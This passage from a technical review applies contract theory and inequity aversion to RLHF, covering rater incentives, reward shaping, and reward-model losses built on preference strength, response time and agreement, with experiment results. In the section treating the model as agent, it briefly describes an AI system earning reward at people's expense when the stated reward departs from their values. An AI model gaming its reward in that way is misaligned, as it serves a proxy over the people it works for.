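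Suppose the principal also observes a second signal $y$. The wage becomes $w(x,y)$, the fraction becomes $f_e(x,y \mid e)/f(x,y \mid e)$, and the wage should depend on $y$ exactly when the fraction does. It does not if the density splits into two factors,

$$f(x,y \mid e) = g(x,y)\,h(x \mid e),$$

because $g$ then cancels. In that case $x$ is a sufficient statistic for effort, meaning that someone who knows $x$ learns nothing more about effort from $y$. Holmström's result, as Englmaier and Wambach (2005), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts under Inequity Aversion*, state it, is that an optimal contract uses every signal that is informative about effort and no others. A signal can qualify without being evidence of effort by itself. A farm worker has no influence on the weather, but a poor harvest in a drought is weaker evidence of idleness than a poor harvest in a good year, so the landlord should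 take the weather into account.

A small example shows why the principal, here an employer, should use informative signals and ignore pure luck. Suppose a worker's utility is the square root of the wage, minus 1.2 if they work hard, and another job offers a utility of 8.8. An employer who could see effort would pay 100, since $\sqrt{100} - 1.2 = 8.8$. Suppose instead that the employer sees only the result of a check, which hard workers pass 80% of the time and idle workers 50%. To make hard work worthwhile, passing must bring at least 4 more units of utility than failing, because $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$. The cheapest wages that achieve this and still match the other job are 116.64 for a pass and 46.24 for a fail, so a hard worker earns 102.56 on average. The extra 2.56 compensates the worker for the risk of failing despite working hard.

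A second, independent check of the same kind would let the employer cut that compensation to about 1.00. Tying pay to a coin flip would instead cost the employer more without giving the worker any more reason to work hard. For example, paying 144 on heads and 64 on tails would cost 104 on average but give the worker the same expected utility as a certain 100.

### An agent who dislikes inequality

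Englmaier and Wambach keep this set-up but let the agent compare their wage $w$ with the principal's share, $x - w$. The principal is ahead by $x - 2w$, and the agent's utility is

$$u(w) - c(e) - \alpha\,G(x - 2w).$$

The function $G$ is zero when the shares are equal and rises ever more steeply as they move apart in either direction, as the square of the gap does. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, each extra dollar of inequality hurts as much as the last. Here small gaps hardly matter and large ones matter a great deal. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much the agent cares, and the condition for the best wage becomes

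$$\frac{1}{u'(w) + 2\alpha\,G'(x - 2w)} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_e(x \mid e)}{f(x \mid e)}.$$

For an agent who is behind, an extra dollar of wage raises their income and also narrows the gap by two dollars, which explains the added term on the left. Profit still affects the wage through the right side, as evidence of effort, but it now also affects the wage through the left side, because it determines the gap between the two shares.

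Three considerations determine how steeply the wage should rise with profit. A flat wage protects the agent from risk, while letting the agent keep every extra dollar gives full incentives. Fairness requires giving the agent half of each extra dollar, which keeps the gap between the principal's and agent's payoffs constant. If the principal can see effort and the agent is indifferent to risk, only fairness matters, and the wage rises by exactly 50 cents per dollar. If the agent is risk-averse instead, the wage rises by less. If the agent is indifferent to risk but effort is hidden, it rises by more.

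As $\alpha$ grows, the contract approaches an equal split, $w = x/2$, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Englmaier and Wambach emphasise this move towards linear sharing because standard theory predicts complicated wage schedules, while many real contracts are simple shares. They cite studies of sharecropping in India and Illinois in which 60% to 90% of contracts divided the crop equally.

### Paying for a windfall

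Suppose a firm earns 10 from the agent's work and sometimes receives another 10 because exchange rates move. The principal sees the two amounts separately and can't learn anything about the agent's effort from the windfall. Under Holmström's principle, the agent should be paid the same whether total profit is 10 or 20.

An inequity-averse agent should earn more when the windfall arrives. Englmaier and Wambach write total profit as $x + y$, where effort affects only $x$. Replacing $x$ with $x + y$ in the gap and differentiating the condition for the best wage gives

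$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial y} = \frac{2\alpha\,G''}{4\alpha\,G'' - u''}.$$

The 2005 paper prints this without the 2 in the numerator, but the 2 follows from the paper's first-order condition. For an agent who is indifferent to risk, $u''$ is zero and the fraction is one half, so a windfall of 10 raises the wage by 5. For a risk-averse agent, the fraction is between zero and one half because the agent dislikes a varying wage.

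Suppose the windfall arrives half the time, $G$ is the square of the gap, $\alpha$ is 0.02 and effort is fixed. A risk-neutral agent earns 4 in ordinary times and 9 when the windfall arrives, which averages 6.50 and leaves them 2 behind the principal in both cases. With a single wage for both cases, the agent would be ahead of the principal in ordinary times and far behind when the windfall arrives. The principal would have to pay about 6.94 to leave the agent as well off as before, so ignoring the windfall costs the principal about 0.44 on average.

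This argument assumes that agents compare themselves with the principal. If an agent never learns of the windfall, or doesn't count it as the principal's gain, the reason for sharing it disappears. Englmaier and Wambach support this assumption with a laboratory experiment by Charness and Kuhn, in which workers judged fairness more by comparing themselves with their employer than with each other. They also mention American Airlines, whose chief executive resigned in 2003 after workers who had taken large pay cuts learned that executives had protected their own pensions.

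Evidence that firms pay for luck is easier to find than evidence that they do so because of inequity aversion. Englmaier and Wambach cite a 2001 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who found that chief executives' pay responds as strongly to profits that come from luck as to profits in general. Executives who largely set their own pay might be raising it for their own benefit. Englmaier and Wambach respond that other employees also earn more in firms protected against takeovers. Employers who share gains out of a sense of fairness could explain this, but so could protected managers who use shareholders' money to buy goodwill.

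### Leaving out an informative signal

The principle can also fail in the other direction, when the best contract ignores an informative measure. Suppose a direct measure $m$ of the agent's performance contains information about effort that profit does not. Paying according to $m$ would improve incentives, but the agent would sometimes earn much more or less than half the profit. Englmaier and Wambach show that as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the best contract splits profit equally and ignores $m$, even if $m$ is a better measure than profit. The published version, *Optimal incentive contracts under inequity aversion* (Englmaier and Wambach, 2010), also reports that contracts may include uninformative measures or neglect informative ones.

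The second failure is weaker than the first because the windfall affects the wage for any $\alpha$ above zero, while the proof that the principal should ignore $m$ covers only the limit. At any finite $\alpha$, the fraction in the condition for the best wage still varies with $m$, so the condition implies that the wage should too, as long as the need to motivate effort has a cost. With moderate inequity aversion, the principal would therefore have a reason to drop $m$ entirely only if measuring it or writing it into the contract were costly. Englmaier and Wambach also note that the result fails if the agent subtracts the cost of their own effort before comparing shares, because the fair wage then depends on how hard they worked, and the principal should use every signal of effort.

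Envy between colleagues may also break the principle. Caserta, Ferrante and Reito report in *The art of envy manipulation* that Goel and Thakor argued in 2006 that envy gives agents a further reason to work but obliges the principal to pay higher wages to compensate, so the principal may end up better or worse off. Goel and Thakor also pointed out that fairness concerns can distort the performance measures themselves, so that pay can no longer depend only on the information in the results. In Caserta and colleagues' own model, less skilled workers envy what more skilled workers gain from their contracts. As envy increases, the less skilled workers put in less effort, while the effort of the more skilled does not change.

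Inequity aversion can even help the principal when the performance measure is poor. In *Inequity aversion in multi-task agency problems*, Snegirev and Schöndube-Pirchegger (2026) give the agent two equally productive tasks and a measure that responds more to one than to the other. A self-interested agent would put too much effort into the task with the stronger effect on the measure. They find that when the agent compares their own pay with the principal's, the principal should never offer a contract that leaves the agent envious.

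If the agent has poor alternatives, the only feasible contract gives both sides equal pay, which distorts incentives and makes a self-interested agent the better hire. If the alternatives are good, the principal prefers to pay the agent more than the principal keeps, so that the agent feels guilty. This has a cost but reduces the harm from the lopsided measure, and the principal sometimes gains overall from hiring an inequity-averse agent. An agent who enjoys earning more than the principal makes the problem worse, because they accept lower pay but divide their effort even less evenly.

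### When the rater is the agent

Contract theory applies most directly to the raters, because developers pay them for careful judgements but cannot see how carefully they read. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who chooses a quality level $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The rater judges a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. The rater's utility is a risk-averse function of pay, minus a disutility that rises with $\eta$.

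The developer can estimate $\eta$ by having an expert label some of the same pairs and counting how often the rater and the expert agree. On pairs where a careful rater and the expert would each choose response A 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. On pairs where that probability is closer to 50%, the difference almost vanishes. Liu and colleagues calculate that for three of the four preference datasets they examined, a developer would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to detect carelessness reliably, even with the best possible test. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, checking that many each week means experts redo 10% to 50% of the work, which could remove much of the benefit of using raters.

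They propose giving each rater some pairs twice and counting how often the two answers match. If a careful rater contradicts themselves on 1% of repeated pairs, the answers of someone who is always careful match 99% of the time, while a coin-flipper's still match 50% of the time. For a rater who is careful 90% of the time, one repeated pair reveals as much as roughly 30 expert checks on the 80% pairs, by their formula for the information in a single check.

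The advantage depends on careless raters answering at random. A rater who always picked the longer response would pass every repeat check without reading either response. A bonus for consistency would give raters a reason to follow a rule like this.

Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of paying. Under a bonus contract, the rater receives a base salary plus a fixed bonus if enough of the $n$ checks come out well. Under a linear contract, pay rises in proportion to the share of good checks. They measure how far each leaves the developer short of what it could achieve if it could observe quality directly. With $I$ as the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about small changes in quality, the shortfalls are of order

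$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \ \text{ for the bonus}, \qquad \frac{1}{I\,n} \ \text{ for linear pay}.$$

Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the shortfall to about a quarter with linear pay but only to about half with a bonus, and no other kind of contract improves faster than linear pay. The bonus improves more slowly because raters can let their quality slip closer to the pass mark as the test becomes more accurate, so some careful raters still miss it by bad luck. As in the example of the second check, more information is valuable because it reduces the risk raters bear. If raters were indifferent to risk, a suitable linear contract based on a single check would already achieve the ideal.

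Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study checks that use known correct answers, which the developer doesn't need in *How Humans Help LLMs*. A golden question is a pair with a clear answer that the developer hides among ordinary pairs. They argue that golden questions should leave little room for honest disagreement and should look like the other pairs. They pick candidates by finding the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the human choice over 90% of the time among the 10% of pairs where it was most confident.

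They also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. They compared these golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Getting every golden question right predicted a rater's accuracy on the ordinary pairs better than passing every attention check did. This shows that disguised checks are better at identifying careful raters, but not how much more careful a bonus would make them.

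In both papers, raters care only about their own pay and effort. Adding inequity aversion would change the choice of contract, although neither paper works out how. Suppose two raters earn the wages from the earlier example, 116.64 for passing a check and 46.24 for failing it. If both work hard, there is a 32% chance that one passes and the other fails, in which case their pay differs by 70.40 through luck alone. A developer whose raters compare their pay would have to compensate them for this inequality as well as for the risk.

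Englmaier and Wambach's result for teams suggests a remedy. They show that if two agents with unrelated tasks dislike unequal pay, each one's wage should generally rise when the other does well. For raters, that would mean basing part of the bonus on the group's results, even though a colleague's score reveals nothing about a rater's own care. The drawback is that each rater would gain less from being careful.

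Inequity aversion could also remove the advantage of linear pay, depending on how much raters mind small differences in pay. Under a linear contract, the variance of a rater's pay and the cost of risk both fall in proportion to $1/n$, but the typical difference in pay between two equally careful raters falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the harm is proportional to that difference, so the developer's shortfall would also fall at about this slower rate, which is hardly different from the rate for the bonus. With Englmaier and Wambach's function $G$, small differences hardly matter, so linear pay would keep its advantage.

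Raters might instead compare their pay with the developer's profits. The windfall result would then be a reason, unrelated to the quality of their labels, to pay them more when the company does well. All of these results are about how much to pay raters, and none implies that a developer should give a label less weight in training because its rater had a lucky month.

### When the language model is the agent

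In the other common analogy, the AI system is the agent and the reward is its contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) develops this analogy at length. Contracts have gaps because the people who write them cannot foresee every situation or describe everything they care about. Designers of reward functions have the same difficulty, and the paper concludes that misstated rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. It also notes that a human agent starts with their own wants, while an AI system gets its goal from the designer. A conflict of interest appears once the stated reward departs from what people value, because the system then earns reward at their expense.

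The reasons for Holmström's principle largely disappear in this setting. A developer can raise a reward without spending money, unlike an employer, who pays wages out of profit. The usual training objective, average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, includes no risk aversion, so the developer doesn't need to compensate for risk. An extra signal can still help, but only by bringing the reward closer to what people want.

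Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, work out the best reward in this case. A reward provider chooses the reward first, and the language model then maximises that objective. In their example, the starting model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2. Training on those true values raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%, because the drift penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, and the user's average utility is 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises the neutral share to 69% and average utility to 1.69. The drift penalty acts like the cost of effort in a contract, and the provider gets a better result by exaggerating the user's preferences.

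Wang and colleagues prove that when rewards must lie between zero and a fixed maximum, the best reward gives the maximum to every response above a certain value and zero to every response below it. This threshold equals the average utility that the user ends up with, which is 1.69 in the example. The resulting reward does not show how much better one acceptable response is than another, but the provider still needs to know preference strength to find the threshold, so signals of strength remain useful for constructing the reward. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a reward-shaping method based on this result matched or beat the alternatives in over 66% of comparisons on average, with GPT-4 as the judge.

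Inequity aversion has no obvious place in this analogy. In Englmaier and Wambach's model, the windfall matters because the agent dislikes a gap between their own payoff and the principal's. The usual training objective for a language model has no term for such a dislike, so $\alpha$ is zero and the exception disappears. A developer could penalise responses that treat users unequally, but that penalty would reflect what the developer or the users want, and would not give the model a payoff of its own to compare with theirs.

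A different exception does carry over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work on agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Paying teachers by test scores may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better even though the scores are informative. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI designer may similarly need to weaken the reward for something easy to measure, such as a self-driving car's speed, so that it doesn't overwhelm the reward for something harder to measure, such as cooperation with other drivers. In some cases the designer should leave out the measurable part. A developer with reliable ratings of factual accuracy but poor ratings of tact could face the same choice. This problem can arise even if the agent doesn't dislike inequality.

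### When the learner only infers preferences

Training a reward model on finished comparisons involves no agent to motivate, because the raters have already done the work and the developer is trying to learn what they prefer. Neither of Englmaier and Wambach's results applies directly to this task. In their results, a principal should share a windfall because leaving it out of the wage would widen the gap between the principal's share and the agent's, and should ignore a good performance measure because using it would make those shares unequal. Using response time to estimate preference strength changes nobody's pay, so it creates no inequality for the developer to offset.

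A signal that is useless for setting wages may be useful for inference, and the reverse, because the two uses have different tests. Under Holmström's test, a signal is useful if it reveals something about effort, whereas a reward model can use any signal that helps to explain choices. For example, an inequity-averse rater's choices may depend on a windfall that reveals nothing about their effort. Response time may be a poor basis for pay, because raters can easily change their pace once money depends on it, but it may still be good evidence of preference strength if nobody has given them a reason to do so.

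Suppose a developer uses a model like that of Agarwal and colleagues to estimate each rater's reliability and weight their labels, then starts basing bonuses on the same estimate. Raters now have a reason to give whatever answers raise their estimated reliability, and they may resent colleagues who score higher. The contract results then apply to the bonuses.

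## Training experiments with confidence, strength and agreement

To use an extra signal, a developer has to build it into the reward model's training loss. For one comparison, let $d = r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)$ be the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is then $-\ln\sigma(d)$. Researchers have changed this loss in five main ways.

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Where the signal enters |
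|---|---|---|
| Added margin | $-\ln\sigma(d-m)$ | The margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences |
| Weight | $-w\ln\sigma(d)$ | The weight $w$ is larger for stronger preferences |
| Soft label | $-t\ln\sigma(d)-(1-t)\ln\sigma(-d)$ | The label $t$ is the share of raters who chose $y_c$ |
| Ranking | $-\ln\dfrac{e^{d}}{1+e^{d}+\sum_i e^{d_i}}$ | The sum covers comparisons with weaker preferences |
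| Learned variance | $-\ln\sigma\big(d/q(x)\big)$ | The scale $q(x)$ is larger for prompts where choices are noisier |

The example about the blue sky shows how the margin, the weight and the soft label differ. Suppose four raters judge the pair and three choose the Rayleigh answer. The dataset includes one of those three choices, made by a rater who marked the answer as clearly better. The developer could convert that mark into a margin of 1 or a weight of 2, or convert the vote into a soft label of 0.75. In the table below, the pull is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens. Training widens the gap when the pull is positive and narrows it when the pull is negative.

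| Loss | Loss at a gap of 1.2 | Pull at 1.2 | Loss at a gap of 3 | Pull at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin of 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Weight of 2 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Soft label of 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.02 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

At a gap of 1.2, the margin and the weight both roughly double the gradient that pushes the two scores apart. The soft label draws the scores slightly together, because its loss is lowest when the model predicts a 75% chance, a gap of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The other losses keep widening the gap however large it is.

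The margin and the weight have very different effects when the model disagrees with the rater. If the model favoured the vague answer by 3, the pull would be 0.95 with the ordinary loss, 0.98 with the margin and 1.91 with the weight. If the rater ticked "clearly better" by mistake, the weight therefore doubles the influence of that label, while the margin hardly changes it.

Giving every judgement of a pair the same weight does not change the best reward gap for that pair. The weight only affects which pairs the model fits best when it cannot fit them all. If evaluators on one side feel more strongly and their judgements get more weight, the best gap changes. With a 77 to 23 split and double weight for the majority, it rises from 1.2 to 1.9.

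A soft label based on a vote contains no more information than the individual votes. Its loss of 0.56 is the average of the ordinary losses on the four raters' votes, three at 0.26 and one at 1.46, so training on the four votes separately would have the same effect.

### Strength ratings at Meta and NVIDIA

In 2023, Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 with an added margin, which was larger for pairs that raters had marked as more clearly different. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta found the margin could make its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were easy to tell apart, though those pairs are already the easiest for a reward model to rank correctly.

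Meta then dropped the margin because it helped less as the amount of data grew (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). A reward model estimates preference strength from similar pairs, and a larger dataset contains more of them.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025) compared two ways of using strength ratings from 1 to 3, as margins and as weights on the loss. Chittepu and colleagues report that the weighted loss, which NVIDIA called scaled Bradley–Terry, performed better than the margin loss used for Llama 2. Weighting a comparison by 3 has the same effect as including it in the dataset three times. With weights, the developer only has to decide how much more a strong preference should count than a weak one, whereas a margin requires them to decide how many units of reward "slightly better" is worth.

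### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids both decisions because it uses only the order of the signals. When the signal is response time, the method works as follows.

1. The developer sorts the comparisons into strata, for example one for each rater.
2. Within each stratum, the developer ranks the comparisons from the fastest answer to the slowest, which should put the strongest preference first.
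3. The developer adds a virtual anchor at the bottom of each ranking, an imaginary comparison whose gap is always zero.
4. Training adjusts the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two items. It fills the ranking from the top, and at each step the chance of picking a comparison is proportional to $e^{d}$. For $k$ comparisons in order of strength, with gaps $d_1$ to $d_k$, the loss is

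$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln \frac{e^{d_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{d_i}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is the anchor, which represents a gap of zero because $e^0 = 1$. Without it, subtracting 10 from every gap would leave the loss unchanged, so the model could learn the right order of strengths and still predict that raters prefer the responses they rejected. With it, a gap must be positive to rank above the anchor. If a stratum contains only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix comparisons with and without a strength signal.

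Suppose a rater takes two seconds to choose the Rayleigh answer in the sky pair and six seconds to choose an answer in another pair. The model's gaps are 1.2 for the sky pair and 2.0 for the other. It already predicts both choices correctly, so the ordinary loss would slowly widen both gaps. Because the rater was faster on the sky pair, the ranking loss instead widens that gap with a pull of 0.72 and narrows the other with a pull of −0.51.

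Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated raters. In each of 100 runs, a random neural network assigned utilities to items with 20 attributes, and the reward model trained on 50 comparisons. In the noise-free setting, the rater always chose the better item, and response time depended exactly on the utility difference. The other two settings had error rates of about 8%. One combined Bradley–Terry choices with noisy response times, and the other generated both choices and times from the drift-diffusion model. The comparisons were divided into five strata, each with its own random response speed. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons.

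| Training method | Noise-free | Bradley–Terry with noisy times | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank with all strata pooled | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| Regression on response times | 64.2% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the results of training on choices alone. It also learned the sizes of the gaps in utility between items better. Kaufmann and colleagues measured this with a metric they introduced, the Pearson distance correlation. It is the correlation, across random pairs of items, between the true and predicted absolute differences in utility. A value of 1 means that the predicted differences rise linearly with the true ones, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about distance.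 The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.67 in the noise-free setting but only from 0.50 to 0.56 with drift-diffusion, the setting closest to how psychologists think people choose.

The results for pooled strata and for regression show that handling differences between raters matters a great deal. The pooled version does slightly better than training on choices alone according to the paper's text, but worse in all three settings according to its tables. The regression method assumes a fixed formula linking response time to utility. When every stratum had the same speed and the formula was right, it scored 83.2% in the noise-free setting, compared with 81.5% for ResponseRank. When speeds varied, it fell more than 13 points below training on choices alone. A developer who is unsure of the formula therefore stands to lose far more than they could gain by assuming one.

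### Human signals on MultiPref

The test with real raters used MultiPref, in which 227 people judged 10,461 pairs of responses. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reward model on one randomly chosen judgement of each pair. They dropped ties, which made up 26% of the judgements. They repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds, each with its own train-test split.

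The experiments compared three signals: stated strength, response time and agreement. Stated strength was the rater's own label of slight or clear, and response time was the total time the rater spent on the pair. The agreement score averaged all four raters' judgements. A clear preference for one response counted as 1, a slight preference as 0.5, and preferences for the other response counted against it. If two raters clearly preferred a response, one slightly preferred it and one slightly preferred the other, the score was $(2 + 0.5 - 0.5)/4 = 0.5$. The agreement score therefore partly reflected stated strength.

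The table shows accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs, labeled by majority vote, and scores on RewardBench 2, a public reward model benchmark with different prompts and responses. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training method | MultiPref test | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, three epochs | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Bradley–Terry, two epochs | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| ResponseRank, random order | 72.2% | 47.7% |
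| ResponseRank, response time | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 73.9% | 53.2% |
| ResponseRank, agreement | 75.4% (with half the data) | 55.6% |

Training with agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over the three-epoch Bradley–Terry model, mainly on safety, mathematics and prompts with several equally good answers. Training with stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.414$). Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people report the strength of their own preferences noisily, and that the method can only rank a slight preference against a clear one. Slight preferences were more common, so a third of the comparisons had no partner and contributed only the ordinary loss.

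Ranking by agreement also reached the Bradley–Terry model's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs, but it required about 2.8 times as many human judgements. Computing agreement takes four judgements per pair, while the Bradley–Terry model used one. The experiment doesn't include the fair comparison for a developer who has to pay for every judgement, which would be to spend the same money on single judgements of new pairs.

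A second experiment shows that the gain came from more than the extra votes. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with the ordinary loss on soft labels built from the same four judgements. Accuracy on MultiPref rose by 0.3 points and the score on RewardBench 2 fell by 0.4, but neither change was statistically significant. The same information was therefore more useful as a ranking than as a soft label. They chose the training settings using RewardBench 2 scores, which could favour their results on that benchmark, but they used the same settings for every method and found similar results with other settings.

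Rankings in random order contain no information about strength, yet they beat the three-epoch Bradley–Terry model on the MultiPref test by 1.3 points. The Bradley–Terry model scored higher than both when training stopped after two epochs, so it was probably overfitting to MultiPref in the third epoch, and the random rankings probably reduced this. The earlier example shows how they could do so. With gaps of 1.2 and 2.0 in random order, the average pull is 0.33 on the smaller gap and −0.07 on the larger one, so the loss limits large gaps even when the order is random. On RewardBench 2, random rankings lowered the score by 4.9 points. An improvement on the MultiPref test alone is therefore poor evidence that a signal is informative.

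Response time did no better than random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's procedure hid any signal, because the recorded time also included the other ratings and the written justifications. The correlations in the data support this. If agreement is a fair measure of preference strength, faster answers should go with higher agreement, but the typical within-rater correlation between response time and agreement was only −0.08. Response time correlated much more strongly with text length (0.47).

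Controlling for length did not help either. When Kaufmann and colleagues compared only texts of similar length, the correlation between response time and agreement weakened to −0.05. Raters agreed slightly less about longer texts, so length accounted for part of the already weak link between response time and strength. The result is evidence against using the total time from a long questionnaire, but it does not show whether the time taken to make a single quick choice would work better.

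The best ranking length depends on how reliable the signal is. With clean agreement scores, performance improved as Kaufmann and colleagues lengthened the rankings from two comparisons to about five. When they shuffled the scores of half the comparisons, the longer rankings performed worse than the Bradley–Terry model, while rankings of two were much less affected. They therefore used rankings of two for response time.

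The ResponseRank experiments did not use any of these reward models to train a language model. The only tests of a trained policy were in simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or merging a car into traffic. The preferences and their strengths came from the task's true reward, so the strength signal was perfect. In the merging task, policies trained with ResponseRank earned an average reward of 12.1, compared with 11.6 for those trained with the Bradley–Terry model. In the walking task, the ResponseRank policies did slightly worse at the end of training. With five runs per setting, most of the differences were within the margin of error.

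### Learning how noisy each prompt is

Raters can choose inconsistently when a prompt is unclear, even if one response is much better. A learned variance accounts for this by dividing the gap by a scale $q(x)$ that depends on the prompt. With $q = 2$, a gap of 1.2 predicts that 65% of raters will choose the Rayleigh answer instead of 77%. If a rater then picks the vague answer, the gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.32 instead of 0.77, so a surprising label on a noisy prompt changes the model less.

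Choices alone cannot determine the scale, just as they cannot separate a rater's reliability from the strength of their preference. The developer needs an anchor, something that fixes the size of the gaps in known units. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use stated strength for this. Their main loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{d - m}{q(x)}\right),$$

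where the margin $m$ is the rater's strength rating of 1, 2 or 3. The scale changes how sharply the loss punishes a gap that falls short of the margin, but not the margin itself. A variant that divides only the gap, $\sigma(d/q(x) - m)$, demands a larger gap on noisier prompts.

Even known margins may not be enough to determine the scale. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the values of $(d-m)/q(x)$ for a prompt determine it if and only if no set of numbers, one for each response, has differences equal to all the margins. Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C, each with a margin of 1, and A to C with a margin of 2. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce these margins, so the scale can't be determined. If the margin between A and C is 1 instead, no such numbers exist and the scale can be determined.

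Real datasets rarely meet this condition because most prompts have only one pair of responses. Excluding a few records that compare a response with itself, it holds for 12 of the 22,756 training prompts in HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset with human strength ratings, and for none in HelpSteer2. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt, and limit its output to between 0.5 and 2. The network learns from the gaps given by five pilot models, each of which scores only prompts outside its own training data. They acknowledge that the fitted scale may partly reflect the pilot models' errors rather than noise among raters.

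Response length can also distort the reward scale. The experiments use DPO, in which a response's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. This logarithm is a sum over all the words in the response, so prompts whose responses vary more in length can appear noisier. The best method in the experiments divides each reward by the length of the response.

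Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on HelpSteer3. A separate reward model, Skywork, then compared the trained model's responses with those of an ordinary DPO model on 800 prompts.

| Training method | Wins against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| Strength margins | 54.8% |
| Strength margins and learned scale | 55.8% |
| Strength margins, adjusted for length | 56.6% |
| Strength margins and learned scale, adjusted for length | 65.3% |
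| SimPO, adjusted for length, no strength ratings | 58.9% |

The human strength ratings alone brought a modest gain, and almost none (50.6%) on a smaller, one-billion-parameter model. SimPO, an existing method that ignores strength ratings, did better than margins with a length adjustment. The learned scale added about one point without the length adjustment and almost nine points with it. In a direct comparison of the two length-adjusted versions, the one with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time.

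A second test used GPT-4.1 as the judge and corrected for response length. The full method beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers in 21.6% of comparisons, versus 17.8% without the learned scale and 16.4% for ordinary DPO. These results show gains in the trained policy from human signals, which the ResponseRank tests do not show. However, each method was trained only once, and no person judged the responses. The method also used more computing power than DPO because of the pilots.

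Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether stated strength is informative in HelpSteer3. They hid one rater's judgement and looked at pairs on which all the other raters preferred the same response. When the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, the hidden rater agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When it was higher, the hidden rater agreed in all 3,929 cases. Stated strength therefore adds information beyond the choice itself. However, the perfect agreement suggests that NVIDIA may have removed conflicting judgements before releasing the data, which would exaggerate the relationship.

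### Comparing one preference with another

Two raters who agree on which response is better may still give different strength ratings, because "slightly" means different things to them. Chittepu and colleagues propose asking an easier question: is A's advantage over B larger than C's advantage over D? The two comparisons can come from different prompts. If $d_s$ is the gap for the stronger preference and $d_w$ the gap for the weaker one, the loss is

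$$-\ln\sigma(d_s - d_w).$$

The weaker preference's gap, $d_w$, acts as the margin for the stronger one, so no one has to set the margin by hand. Training treats $d_w$ as fixed, since the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. In the earlier example, the gap is 1.2 for the stronger preference and 2.0 for the weaker. This loss widens the smaller gap with a pull of 0.69 and leaves the larger one alone, while ResponseRank would also narrow the larger one. Because the margins made training unstable, Chittepu and colleagues cap them and compute them from a slowly changing copy of the model.

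No people judged which preferences were stronger in these experiments. In the main experiment, the labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models score responses, and a preference counted as stronger if the difference in scores was larger. The experiment tested two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. The balanced method gave every preference the stronger role equally often. The random method drew pairs of preferences at random, so strong preferences had that role more often and influenced training more. Both methods were applied to DPO with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback, evaluated the resulting policies.

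| Training method | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Wins against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | |
| Margins from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Weights from the scores | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, balanced | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

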